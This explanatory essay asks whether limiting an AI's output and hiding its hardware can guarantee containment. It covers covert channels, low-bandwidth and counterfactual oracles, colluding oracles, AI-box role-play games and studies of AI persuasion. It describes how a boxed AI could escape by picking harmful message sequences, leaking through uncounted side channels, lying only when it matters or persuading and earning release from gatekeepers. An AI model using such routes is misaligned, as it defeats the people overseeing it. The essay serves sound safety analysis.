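# Why limiting an AI's output and hiding its hardware do not guarantee containment

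## What is an AI box, and what would it have to guarantee?

An AI box, or sandbox, is a computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it except through approved channels. Sandboxes are common in computing, and web browsers use them to run code from unfamiliar websites. In AI safety, the hope is that a secure box would let people study and use an AI they do not trust without first having to show that its goals are good. One version of the proposal lets very little information out of the box and gives the AI no knowledge of the machine that runs it. Critics answer that such a box blocks only the escape routes its designers thought of. How serious this objection is depends on what the box is supposed to guarantee, and people on both sides have meant different things by that.

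The box is meant to contain an *unfriendly AI*, one whose goals conflict with human interests. This conflict can arise without malice, for example if programmers specify a goal carelessly. The hardest AI to contain is a *superintelligence*, which far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. A boxed AI that people use only to answer questions is an *oracle*, and the person who reads its answers and could release it is the *gatekeeper*. A *side channel* is an unintended route by which information enters or leaves a system, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws. LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed boxing, lists two challenges, which are keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from persuading someone to let it out. The worry about persuasion became well known through role-plays in which a person playing the AI persuaded some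 gatekeepers to release it.

### Why leaving would serve almost any goal

An AI system can have reasons to escape its box even if it has no interest in harming anyone. An oracle whose only goal is to answer questions correctly would answer better with more computers, and those are outside the box. It would also score better if it could influence which questions people ask, and it can't answer anything once someone has switched it off. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) apply this reasoning to the testing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. They argue that some natural ways of giving such a system goals would also give it incentives to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something dangerous.

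This argument gives an AI a reason to leave, but it doesn't show that the AI would intend to. An AI would gain nothing from escaping if its goal concerned only events inside the box, or if it attached no value to anything after its next answer. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, treats designing such preferences as a branch of boxing theory, alongside building the sandbox. But a developer who could confirm that an AI had these preferences would need the box much less. The box is most useful when nobody can confirm them, and the cautious assumption then is that the AI would use an exit if it found one.

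### From leaky programs to boxed oracles

The problem of confining a program is older than the worry about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives confidential data to a program, the "service", that somebody else owns. The customer can stop the service from reading files it should not see. Stopping it from passing the customer's data to its owner is harder, and such a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called preventing these leaks the confinement problem. He required a solution to make any program, once confined, unable to leak data.

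Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the service can write to and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to see. The service could encode a few bits about the customer in it. Covert channels are features of the system that nobody designed for communication, such as the load that a running program places on a shared computer. This signal may be faint and slow, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can carry data through it reliably as long as the program has any effect on the load. Shmatikov's lecture on the paper, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, adds power consumption and the timing of events to the list. Security researchers often use "side channel" for accidental leaks and "covert channel" for deliberate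 ones. The difference matters little for a box, because a program inside that detects an accidental leak can then use it deliberately, so "side channel" can serve for both.

Lampson thought confinement was possible in principle. The customer, or software the customer trusts, has to determine everything that the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer works out the bill, and the owner accepts or refuses it. Where that takes too many resources, the customer can instead accept a limit on how much information the covert channels carry. Both remedies require somebody to find the channels first, but Lampson wrote that "There is not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". For the sake of argument, he treated his own examples as a complete list because they covered every possibility he could think of. In a 1975 reply, summarized in lecture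 slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner said that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the whole system down unreasonably.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applied the problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked whether anyone could build a "leakproof" environment for a superintelligence. Yampolskiy kept Lampson's distinction between legitimate and covert channels and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement. He claimed only that it "might delay" the harm. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers a little more time.

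Confining an AI differs from confining Lampson's service in two ways. Lampson's leak needs an outside accomplice who knows where to look, while a boxed AI might start without one and have to recruit one or do without. Lampson's customer also fears disclosure, whereas the operators of a box fear what the AI might bring about. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that because of this second difference, we can no longer assume that limiting how much information escapes also limits how much harm results. A capable sender can use the little information it is allowed to send for whatever matters most.

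*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest early treatment of the oracle. A shorter companion paper, Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, distinguishes controlling what an AI can do from controlling what it is motivated to do, and classes boxing as the first kind of control. Part of the case for oracles is political, since libertarians and communists would disagree about what a safe autonomous AI should value but could agree on a safe oracle, which stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong rates oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, and thinks that a well-made physical box would leave persuasion and trickery as the only ways out. He also denies that boxing alone would make a superintelligence safe. These two judgments are compatible, but people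 often quote one without the other.

### The two restrictions

An output limit is a cap on how many bits of information the AI may send out, per answer or in total. One bit can answer one yes-or-no question, and *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ different messages. Armstrong's example is an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so a hundred replies carry at most about 158 bits. By comparison, a page of plain text with 3,000 characters of eight bits each takes up 24,000 bits. For the cap to hold, the operators have to count everything an observer could learn from a reply, including from when it arrives, because the AI can also send information by choosing when to answer.

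The limit is meant to keep an AI from exporting anything large and from persuading people. A working copy of the AI, or a long, complex program, would not fit in 158 bits. Armstrong expects that an oracle confined to three answers would need considerably longer to manipulate anyone, but he adds that every further question gives it another opportunity, and that true-looking answers could still push people in a direction the AI chose.

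Hardware hiding means keeping the AI from knowing anything about the physical machine it runs on, such as the type of processor, how the memory works, or what else shares the building's power supply. In the mild form, the operators withhold documents and data on these subjects. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) also describes a strong form, in which the AI's whole environment reveals nothing significant about the outside world.

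Hiding the hardware is meant to keep an AI from discovering side channels. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for software and hardware to isolate dangerous AI models, warns that an AI might examine the control software or the machine beneath it to subvert them later. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also treats information leaking *into* the box as a danger, since knowledge of the outside could help an AI find weaknesses. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences* takes the underlying principle from control theory, which holds that a system with too little information about its surroundings cannot steer them effectively. Armstrong was doubtful and ranked limits on input below other measures, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question people asked it, and they would have no way to calculate how much they had revealed.

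People combine a limit on an AI's output with secrecy about its hardware because each measure covers a gap that the other leaves. A prison might similarly censor and shorten an inmate's letters while keeping the building plans locked up. Short letters do not stop the inmate from digging a tunnel, and an inmate who has never seen the plans can still charm a guard by post. The argument is that the limit restricts how many bits the AI can send through the official channel, while secrecy denies it the knowledge to find another. This works only if those two cases cover every possibility. The main objection is that a sufficiently able AI may find a *third option*, a route out of the box that its designers did not consider and so did not close.

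### Three claims about a box

"The box is safe" can mean that the box reduces risk, making an escape less likely than it would be without the box. A leaky box can do this, and so can one that only delays an escape until somebody notices the attempt. Yampolskiy claims only risk reduction for his protocol, as does Armstrong when he writes "strictly safer". In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) calls this "Safer AI" and contrasts it with AI that is 100 percent safe. He also argues that safety cannot be partial where human survival is at stake. That goes too far, because halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth a great deal however bad the catastrophe would be. He is right, though, that reducing the risk does not guarantee safety.

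A stronger claim is that the box holds every AI up to some stated level of ability. A prison's minimum or maximum security rating is a claim of this sort, and Babcock and his coauthors similarly distinguish light, medium and heavy containment. Operators can support a rating by having skilled people or AI systems attack the box. If the attackers keep failing, operators can be more confident that the box will hold others no more capable than they are. But to apply the rating, operators have to know how good their AI is at the particular skills an escape would require, and it may have improved since they last measured it. The sandbox failures of 2026, in which AI agents gained access to the internet, are most relevant to claims of this kind.

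The safety guarantee in dispute is the strongest claim made for an AI box, that it will hold any AI, however capable. Such a guarantee needs a justification for believing that no harmful escape will occur. This is easy to provide if nobody wants anything from the AI, but difficult if the box must also let out something useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagine computers buried under a dozen meters of concrete and call such an AI "safe, but useless". They add that the debate now looks quaint because AI companies routinely connect their systems to the internet.

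*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) puts the strongest claim in exact terms, building on Lampson and Yampolskiy. Let *M* be a deterministic computer that turns inputs into outputs, and let "classified" information be whatever would harm humanity if other agents had free access to it. *M* is contained if it meets two conditions:

- the way *M* carries out its computation neither encodes nor entails a leak of classified information;
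- for every input on which *M* gives an answer, the answer itself neither encodes nor entails such a leak.

The condition on the computation covers side channels, and the condition on the answers covers the approved output. An output limit addresses only the answers, and it restricts their size, while the definition restricts what they reveal. Testing cannot establish that the conditions hold for "every input", because a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. As Chalmers noticed, if everything about the real world counts as classified, a fully contained machine cannot help with any real problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue from the theory of computation that no general guarantee of containment is possible.

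A single escape would show that the box does not guarantee containment, though the box could still reduce risk. A thousand failed escape attempts by human testers would be good evidence that the box can contain a human-level system, but almost no evidence for the guarantee, because the guarantee covers systems more capable than any of the testers.

The prison comparison stops being helpful here because guards and inmates have the same kind of mind and body. A warden can list most of what an inmate might try by considering what a resourceful person would do and studying centuries of past escapes. An AI far more capable than its keepers may have strategies that none of them could have thought of. Yudkowsky (2015) calls this *cognitive uncontainability*: people cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in their minds, so they cannot say with confidence what it is unable to do.

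## How much harm can fit through a narrow output channel?

Limiting a superintelligence's output is appealing because operators can count the messages it is able to send, even if they don't understand it and can't list everything it might try. A channel that carries *k* bits allows 2ᵏ different messages, however clever the sender is. But the AI chooses which message to send, and an unfriendly AI will choose the one that best serves its own goals. A safety guarantee therefore requires that people be able to receive any of the 2ᵏ messages, and act on it, without serious harm.

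A single yes-or-no answer often meets this condition, because the operators can think through what they would do after each of the two possible messages. Each further answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so twenty answers allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. An operator who spent one minute on the consequences of each sequence, working day and night, would finish in about two years. Armstrong's hundred replies of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" allow roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, too many for anyone to go through.

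Most sequences of twenty yes-or-no answers will be harmless, but that limits the risk only if the AI can't identify the harmful ones. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences leads to disaster. Operators who tossed coins for the answers would produce it less than once in a million attempts on average. An AI that wants the disaster and can work out which sequence causes it will send that sequence every time. The rarity of harmful sequences therefore shows at most that the box holds AIs up to some level of ability.

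### Small messages with large consequences

A bit distinguishes between two possibilities, and how much the answer matters depends on what the recipient is ready to do with it. In April 1775, American colonists hung lanterns in a Boston church steeple to show which way British troops were leaving the city, one for the land route and two for the water. The signal carried a single bit, which was useful because people across the river had already prepared to act on it. A "yes" from an oracle might likewise settle a bet, start a drug trial or launch a missile. An output limit applies equally to all three because it restricts only the amount of information, whatever the consequences.

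Slowing the channel down does not solve this either. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) quotes a thought experiment by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. You are locked in your home with only limited data access to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free. At that ratio, one day for the masters is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, so a limit of one bit per day would give the prisoner that long to consider each bit.

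Vinge's prisoner still needs something harmful to send. If both possible answers to a question really are safe, thinking about them for 2,700 years won't make either one dangerous. A very tight output limit can therefore support a guarantee for one carefully chosen question. It is harder to extend that guarantee to enough questions, or long enough answers, to make the oracle worth building.

### Why limits work better against theft than against bad advice

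Output limits have a clearer use in stopping someone from stealing an AI. A model's *weights* are the numbers, produced by training, that determine what the model can do. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, but a harmful message may take up very little. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes about 11.6 days to send, while a message of 1,000 characters, at one byte each, takes a thousandth of a second.

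| Rate of outbound data | One terabyte of weights | A 1,000-character message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 0.001 seconds |
| 32 kilobytes per second | about 1 year | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | about 250,000 years | 2 hours 13 minutes |

A terabyte of model weights is a billion times larger than a one-kilobyte message. Operators can therefore limit output enough to make stealing the weights very slow while still delivering ordinary text to customers almost instantly. Harmful text gets through just as quickly. Even at one bit per second, which is far too slow for nearly any commercial use, a one-kilobyte message would arrive in a little over two hours.

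At least one leading AI company, Anthropic, limits outbound bandwidth to protect its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, lists these limits among its security measures. In its announcement that May, Anthropic explained that the size of the weights helps defenders, because an attempt to copy them would produce an unusual flow of data that security systems could detect and block. The company called the controls "preliminary" and expected eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had compromised much of its other security would struggle to get the weights out undetected.

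In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that limits on data flow reduce risk by making large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The protections as a whole were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of working environments cut off from outside networks and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. These measures mainly address human thieves, but a limit on data flow would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself out.

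To block harmful advice, Anthropic uses a different tool called a *classifier*, an AI model that reads the main model's inputs and outputs. Its classifiers block a narrow range of dangerous content, which at first covered only biological weapons. They judge a message by its meaning, so the message's length matters little. Anthropic acknowledged that no classifier is perfect and that outside testers had found a few potentially effective ways to bypass its own, and it then fixed those weaknesses.

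The same report gives a reason to limit the quantity of output. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company concluded that AI could contribute to such weapons mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. A single fact that anyone can look up adds little. For this kind of harm, less output means less danger, because a person needs a lot of help from the model. But a boxed AI that chooses its own messages could look for the shortest one that serves its purpose.

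### Yampolskiy's safe questions

Designers can restrict an oracle's answers to different degrees. In his 2012 paper, Yampolskiy describes a range from oracles that answer any question to ones that reply only "yes", "no" or "unknown" on a single subject.

Yampolskiy's earlier confinement protocol is near the strict end. It relies on "safe questions", which have restricted answers that a human could eventually find without the AI. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that look equally promising, and each would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. The answer fits into one bit, and if it is wrong, the cure arrives three years late, which could have happened without the AI. A group of experts would review each question before anyone put it to the AI.

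This is a good way to meet the condition that every message must be safe. If the scientist would have been content to toss a coin, both answers are acceptable by the scientist's own standards, and the AI's motives don't matter. But the protocol depends on the reviewers being able to tell when both outcomes really are acceptable. They have to consider the outcomes as well as the odds, since one of the two cures might have a delayed side effect that only the AI can foresee.

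It also assumes that safe questions stay safe when people ask many of them. By answering twenty questions with two possible answers each, the AI chooses one of 1,048,576 possible research programs. It could deliberately choose answers that are harmful in combination, which coin flips would produce only by chance.

Operators who were pleased with the answers might relax the restrictions step by step. An AI whose goals would be easier to reach through a wider channel has a reason to answer well while the channel is narrow, because good answers encourage the operators to widen it. Its record under one set of restrictions is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under looser ones. Operators would need a separate argument that the larger set of possible messages is safe, and they could no longer make that argument by checking every message.

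### Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything else, and that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually get it released. They also assume that the box has no other leaks. Under these assumptions, an oracle that is allowed to say anything will choose an output that frees it. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a list *L* of permitted answers, and the designers make sure that the list contains no answer that would lead to escape.

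For a question with two or three possible answers, the designers can list them by hand. For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating *K*, the length of the shortest harmful message, and permitting only messages shorter than *K*. The design's safety then depends on that estimate, and they offer no method for making it. *K* may have no single value, because it depends on what people have asked and what they are prepared to do with the reply. For example, *K* is one bit if people will launch a missile when the answer is "yes".

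The second assumption is that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. If it also cares about later rewards, it might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together. Using several oracles does not avoid this problem. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The designers trust each oracle's 32 possible messages, but they have no grounds for trusting all 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. If nobody can judge either half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released.

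Armstrong and O'Rourke propose splitting a large question into smaller ones, then checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next. This removes the oracles' opportunity to cooperate, but only if people can check each partial answer on its own. Many questions can't be split this way. Half of a password, for example, is hard to test without the other half.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's third concern is that an answer may bring about the outcome it predicts. Suppose people ask an oracle which company's stock will do best next week, and reward it according to how well its choice performs. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, it can make a stock likely to win that otherwise wouldn't have been. They therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it.

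Figures from one of their experiments show how large this effect could be. In a simulated market, a company's profit after a public forecast was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made a profit of 6, a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 10.5 produces a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, which makes the forecast accurate. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would therefore have a reason to say 10.5, and that single number would raise the profit by three-quarters.

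The experiment tested a different design, the *counterfactual oracle*, which has no output limit. Occasionally the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automatic process compares it with what later happens. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. A small neural network trained this way learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when the forecast was published, because it was predicting what would have happened without publication. This design relies on the AI's motives for safety, so the AI must pursue exactly the reward its designers specified. It must also be unable to manipulate the automatic process that scores its answers.

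### Answers that leave the AI little choice

A long answer can leave an AI little choice about what to output. Suppose people ask for the smaller of the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. The answer may have up to 300 digits, or about 1,000 bits, but only one answer is correct, and a computer can check it quickly by division. If the operators discard everything except the correct factor, the AI can only supply it or fail to supply it, so it controls just one bit of information. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a filter that lets out only verified answers of this sort.

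Advice is different because many answers would satisfy the person who asked. If a thousand business plans all look equally good to the operators, the AI can choose among them for its own reasons, and that choice can carry about ten bits of information. Longer and vaguer requests have more acceptable answers, which gives the AI more freedom. Allowing more precise answers does too. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* notes that letting an oracle give a probability to three significant figures increases the risk, though it may also reduce the number of follow-up questions. Such a figure has about a thousand possible values, so it carries about as much information as six three-way answers.

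A correct answer can still be harmful. The factors of a number that protects a bank's communications would be unique, easy to check and very useful to a thief. When a question has only one correct answer, the AI can't pick the worst of many, but the operators still have to decide whether to release it.

If people cannot check every answer, they could check a sample. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, and testing a random selection of the answers after the oracle has given them. If a thousand tests found no errors, the operators could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than three answers in a thousand were wrong. This helps estimate how reliable the oracle usually is, but it is much less useful against an AI that lies only when a lie would be decisive. If the operators tested a thousand answers out of a million, a single false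 answer would have a 99.9 percent chance of being missed.

Chess offers a way to study advice that people can't fully check. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so an adviser can name one in just over five bits, and one bad move can lose the game. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving a player an adviser much stronger than the player. The adviser's goal is either to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each goal but not which one the adviser has, and the harmful goal is likely enough that always ignoring the advice is better than always following it.

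The experiment would test whether the player can do better than by ignoring the adviser, for example by following only advice the player understands. It would also test what happens as the gap in skill grows. Miller and colleagues argue that if understanding turned out to be the key in chess, it might also be the key to using powerful oracles. They are not very hopeful about oracles in general, and expect the approach to work for a short period at best.

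### Bits that the limit does not count

All these calculations assume that the declared limit is the true one. A declared limit counts only the messages the designers meant to allow, so it leaves out any side channel they did not anticipate. The true limit depends on how many situations an outside observer could tell apart, counting every difference the AI can influence. If there are *m* such situations, up to log₂ *m* bits can leave. Small amounts also add up across sessions and across copies of the AI if the same people see all the answers.

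Every uncounted bit doubles the number of possible messages. If a box with a declared limit of 20 bits actually lets out 30, the AI can choose among more than a billion messages. Operators who had checked all 1,048,576 messages possible with 20 bits would have covered about 0.1 percent of that total.

Computer security researchers have long had to accept some leaks through covert channels that they could not close. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, cites covert channels as an encouraging precedent because researchers successfully studied the problem decades in advance. Part of that success, however, was deciding how much leakage to accept. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Its guidelines treated a covert channel of more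 than 100 bits per second as high, since that was roughly the speed of many older computer terminals. They considered channels of less than one bit per second acceptable in most settings, because removing them could cost a great deal. They also advised that systems should, where possible, be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

Tolerating a leak of one bit per second was a reasonable compromise for an office that wanted to protect large numbers of classified documents. At that rate, a spy could copy 86,400 bits a day, or between three and four pages of plain text, and would need years to copy a filing cabinet. The compromise was weaker for short secrets. The US government's standard cipher at the time used a 56-bit key, which would leak in under a minute. For a boxed superintelligence, the same tolerance would allow the equivalent of one yes-or-no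 answer every second, beyond the output its operators had approved.

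## Is the person who reads the answers part of the box?

An output limit restricts how many bits reach the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper then decides what those bits mean, what to do about them and whether to relax the limit. A safety guarantee therefore has to cover the person as well as the computer.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. If people hope to get new technology from the AI, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. In effect, she becomes the AI's arms and legs. She could follow every rule, never open the box and still advance an unfriendly AI's goals. Gatekeepers can also fail without anyone manipulating them, as staff did in 2026 when they overlooked warnings.

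Much of the debate has been about the narrower question of whether an AI could talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeeper can always type "no", so many people assumed that firmly resolving to refuse would be enough.

### Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment

In 2002, Yudkowsky played the part of the AI in two games. He explained at the time that he wanted to refute people who said they couldn't imagine anything an AI might say that would persuade them to let it out. In March, he talked for at least two hours in a private text chat with Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper and would have received $10 for keeping him in. Russell let him out, and so did David McFadzean in a July game played for $20.

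For these two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum time. Yudkowsky then published fuller rules for later games. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The person playing the AI may lie but can't offer real money or make real threats. The AI player also decides what happens in the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one.

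The AI wins the game only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine doesn't count, although a real AI might need nothing more. In this respect the game is harder for the AI than the situation it represents, where the AI could also cause harm through Alice without her meaning to release it.

Yudkowsky's 2002 page lists only the first two games. In a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports three more, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these and lost the other two, which left him with three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him. The gatekeeper who lost the third game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods.

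Yudkowsky's accounts of the stakes differ. On the 2002 page, he pays the gatekeeper if he fails to get released, while in a footnote on the book's website, the gatekeeper bets $20 and he bets nothing. Either way, a gatekeeper who released him ended up $20 worse off than one who refused.

The players have never published the transcripts. Yudkowsky's reason, given in July 2002, was that readers would see what had worked and decide it wouldn't have worked on them. His worry is sensible, since a different gatekeeper would have faced different arguments. But without the transcripts, outsiders also can't rule out explanations that wouldn't apply to a real box. For example, a gatekeeper might agree to lose because a win for the AI would make people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky denies using any trick and says he "just did it the hard way".

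### Later games

Others have repeated the experiment with mixed results. Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, lost a game in January 2013 and won one as the AI later that year, with $60 at stake. A third person read the log of the second game and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules. These were Tuxedage's own rules, which required the gatekeeper to pay attention and consider each argument. Tuxedage then played the AI twice more, for hundreds of dollars, to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost both times. Even after winning, Tuxedage wrote that gatekeepers should win by default.

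*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a 2024 game in which Datawitch, who had expected to win easily, lost to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake. Several readers were unconvinced. One offered to play gatekeeper and to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could persuade them, and predicted that nobody would accept.

In these games, excluding Tuxedage's loss in January 2013, the person playing the AI won all four with $60 or less at stake but only one of the five with larger sums. This suggests that gatekeepers resist better when they have more money to lose. But the evidence is weak because the players volunteered and people are more likely to report a surprising result. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper without writing it up, and wondered how many others had done the same.

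Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if his five games had been a random sample, three wins would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The games can't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in, or why. But if the reports are honest, some people who were sure they would refuse gave in, so a safety guarantee can't rest on a gatekeeper's confidence.

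The games could either overstate or understate the danger. Every gatekeeper knew that no dangerous AI would get out, which made giving in easier. But their opponents were human and usually had only a few hours. As Datawitch points out, a real gatekeeper might have to resist every working day. Someone with a 99.9 percent chance of holding firm each day has only a 37 percent chance of holding firm for a thousand days in a row.

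### How persuasive are AI systems?

Researchers can now test actual AI systems. The largest comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

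| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, the AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. It raised donations by about 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

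In the study, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Limiting the AI's output made it less persuasive, but it still matched the best humans in the study. Even its shortened replies, at 55 words or roughly 2,600 bits each, were much longer than those of a strict oracle, whose choice between "yes", "no" and "undetermined" carries less than two bits. Nobody has shown that an AI could persuade someone to release it with answers that short.

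When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's average effect on their policy views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Similarly, the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage thought it over afterward and no longer agreed with the decision to release the AI. A compulsory waiting period between deciding to open a box and opening it could therefore prevent some mistakes, particularly if the AI can't talk to anyone in the meantime.

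Changing someone's view of a housing policy is quite different from persuading a gatekeeper to break a rule. The participants had no duty to resist and no training, and they faced no consequences for changing their minds. Persuasion that shifts opinions by 13 points on average might not move a determined gatekeeper at all. These results are only weak evidence that a gatekeeper would agree to release an AI.

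These results are more relevant to the gatekeeper's other job, which is judging whether the AI's advice is safe to follow. Like a policy debate, this requires weighing many claims about an open question. Participants did this poorly. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones. A gatekeeper could take more time and consult experts, but the AI might know far more than the experts.

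### Could an AI earn its release?

An AI might not have to argue for its release. In 2001, a year before Yudkowsky's first game, a contributor to an online discussion of AI "jails" imagined a boxed superintelligence that is always pleasant, never asks to leave, and receives visitors one at a time. One visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire, another with advice that saves her marriage, and another with the formula for a drug that cures schizophrenia.

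The visitors themselves ask for the AI to be given more to do. The billionaire offers a fortune to have the AI run an investment fund, the wife wants it to counsel other couples, and the scientist asks for a laboratory where it can develop more drugs. If the gatekeeper refuses, the board of directors, the government or an employee with a backup copy may decide otherwise. Nobody has been deceived, and every request would help people if the AI is as good as it seems.

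Choosing a stubborn gatekeeper may not be enough, because other people can overrule or replace the gatekeeper. The AI wouldn't need superhuman persuasion for this to happen. An organization could refuse to treat good service as evidence of good intentions, since an unfriendly AI would also behave well while confined. But it would have to keep refusing while competitors or sick patients waited for the benefits.

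A related field experiment tested whether an AI could use people's familiarity with it to influence them without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. Over the first four weeks, users' average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

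The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert effect was about 1 percentage point and the open effect about 21. The covert effect was small partly because four in ten people in that group never heard the chatbot mention the policy. But those who heard more about it were no more persuaded, and the group as a whole was somewhat more likely to suspect that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

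This is good evidence that familiarity alone doesn't give today's chatbots much hidden influence. It is little evidence about whether an AI could earn its release through good service, because the chatbot in the experiment wasn't trying to gain more access and had no remarkable benefits to offer. The imagined visitors lobby for the AI because it has visibly helped them, which requires no hidden message.

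### Would trained guards do better?

One safeguard is to choose gatekeepers carefully and train them, and even a brief warning helps. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in participants' political views by about 48 percent, from about 8 points out of 100 to a little over 4. Telling people which side the AI would take did not measurably improve on the general warning.

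In a shopping experiment described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), an AI actively promoted sponsored products. Labeling these products and warning people about the promotion only slightly reduced how often they chose one, to 55.5 percent of the time. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored products first, people chose one 26.8 percent of the time.

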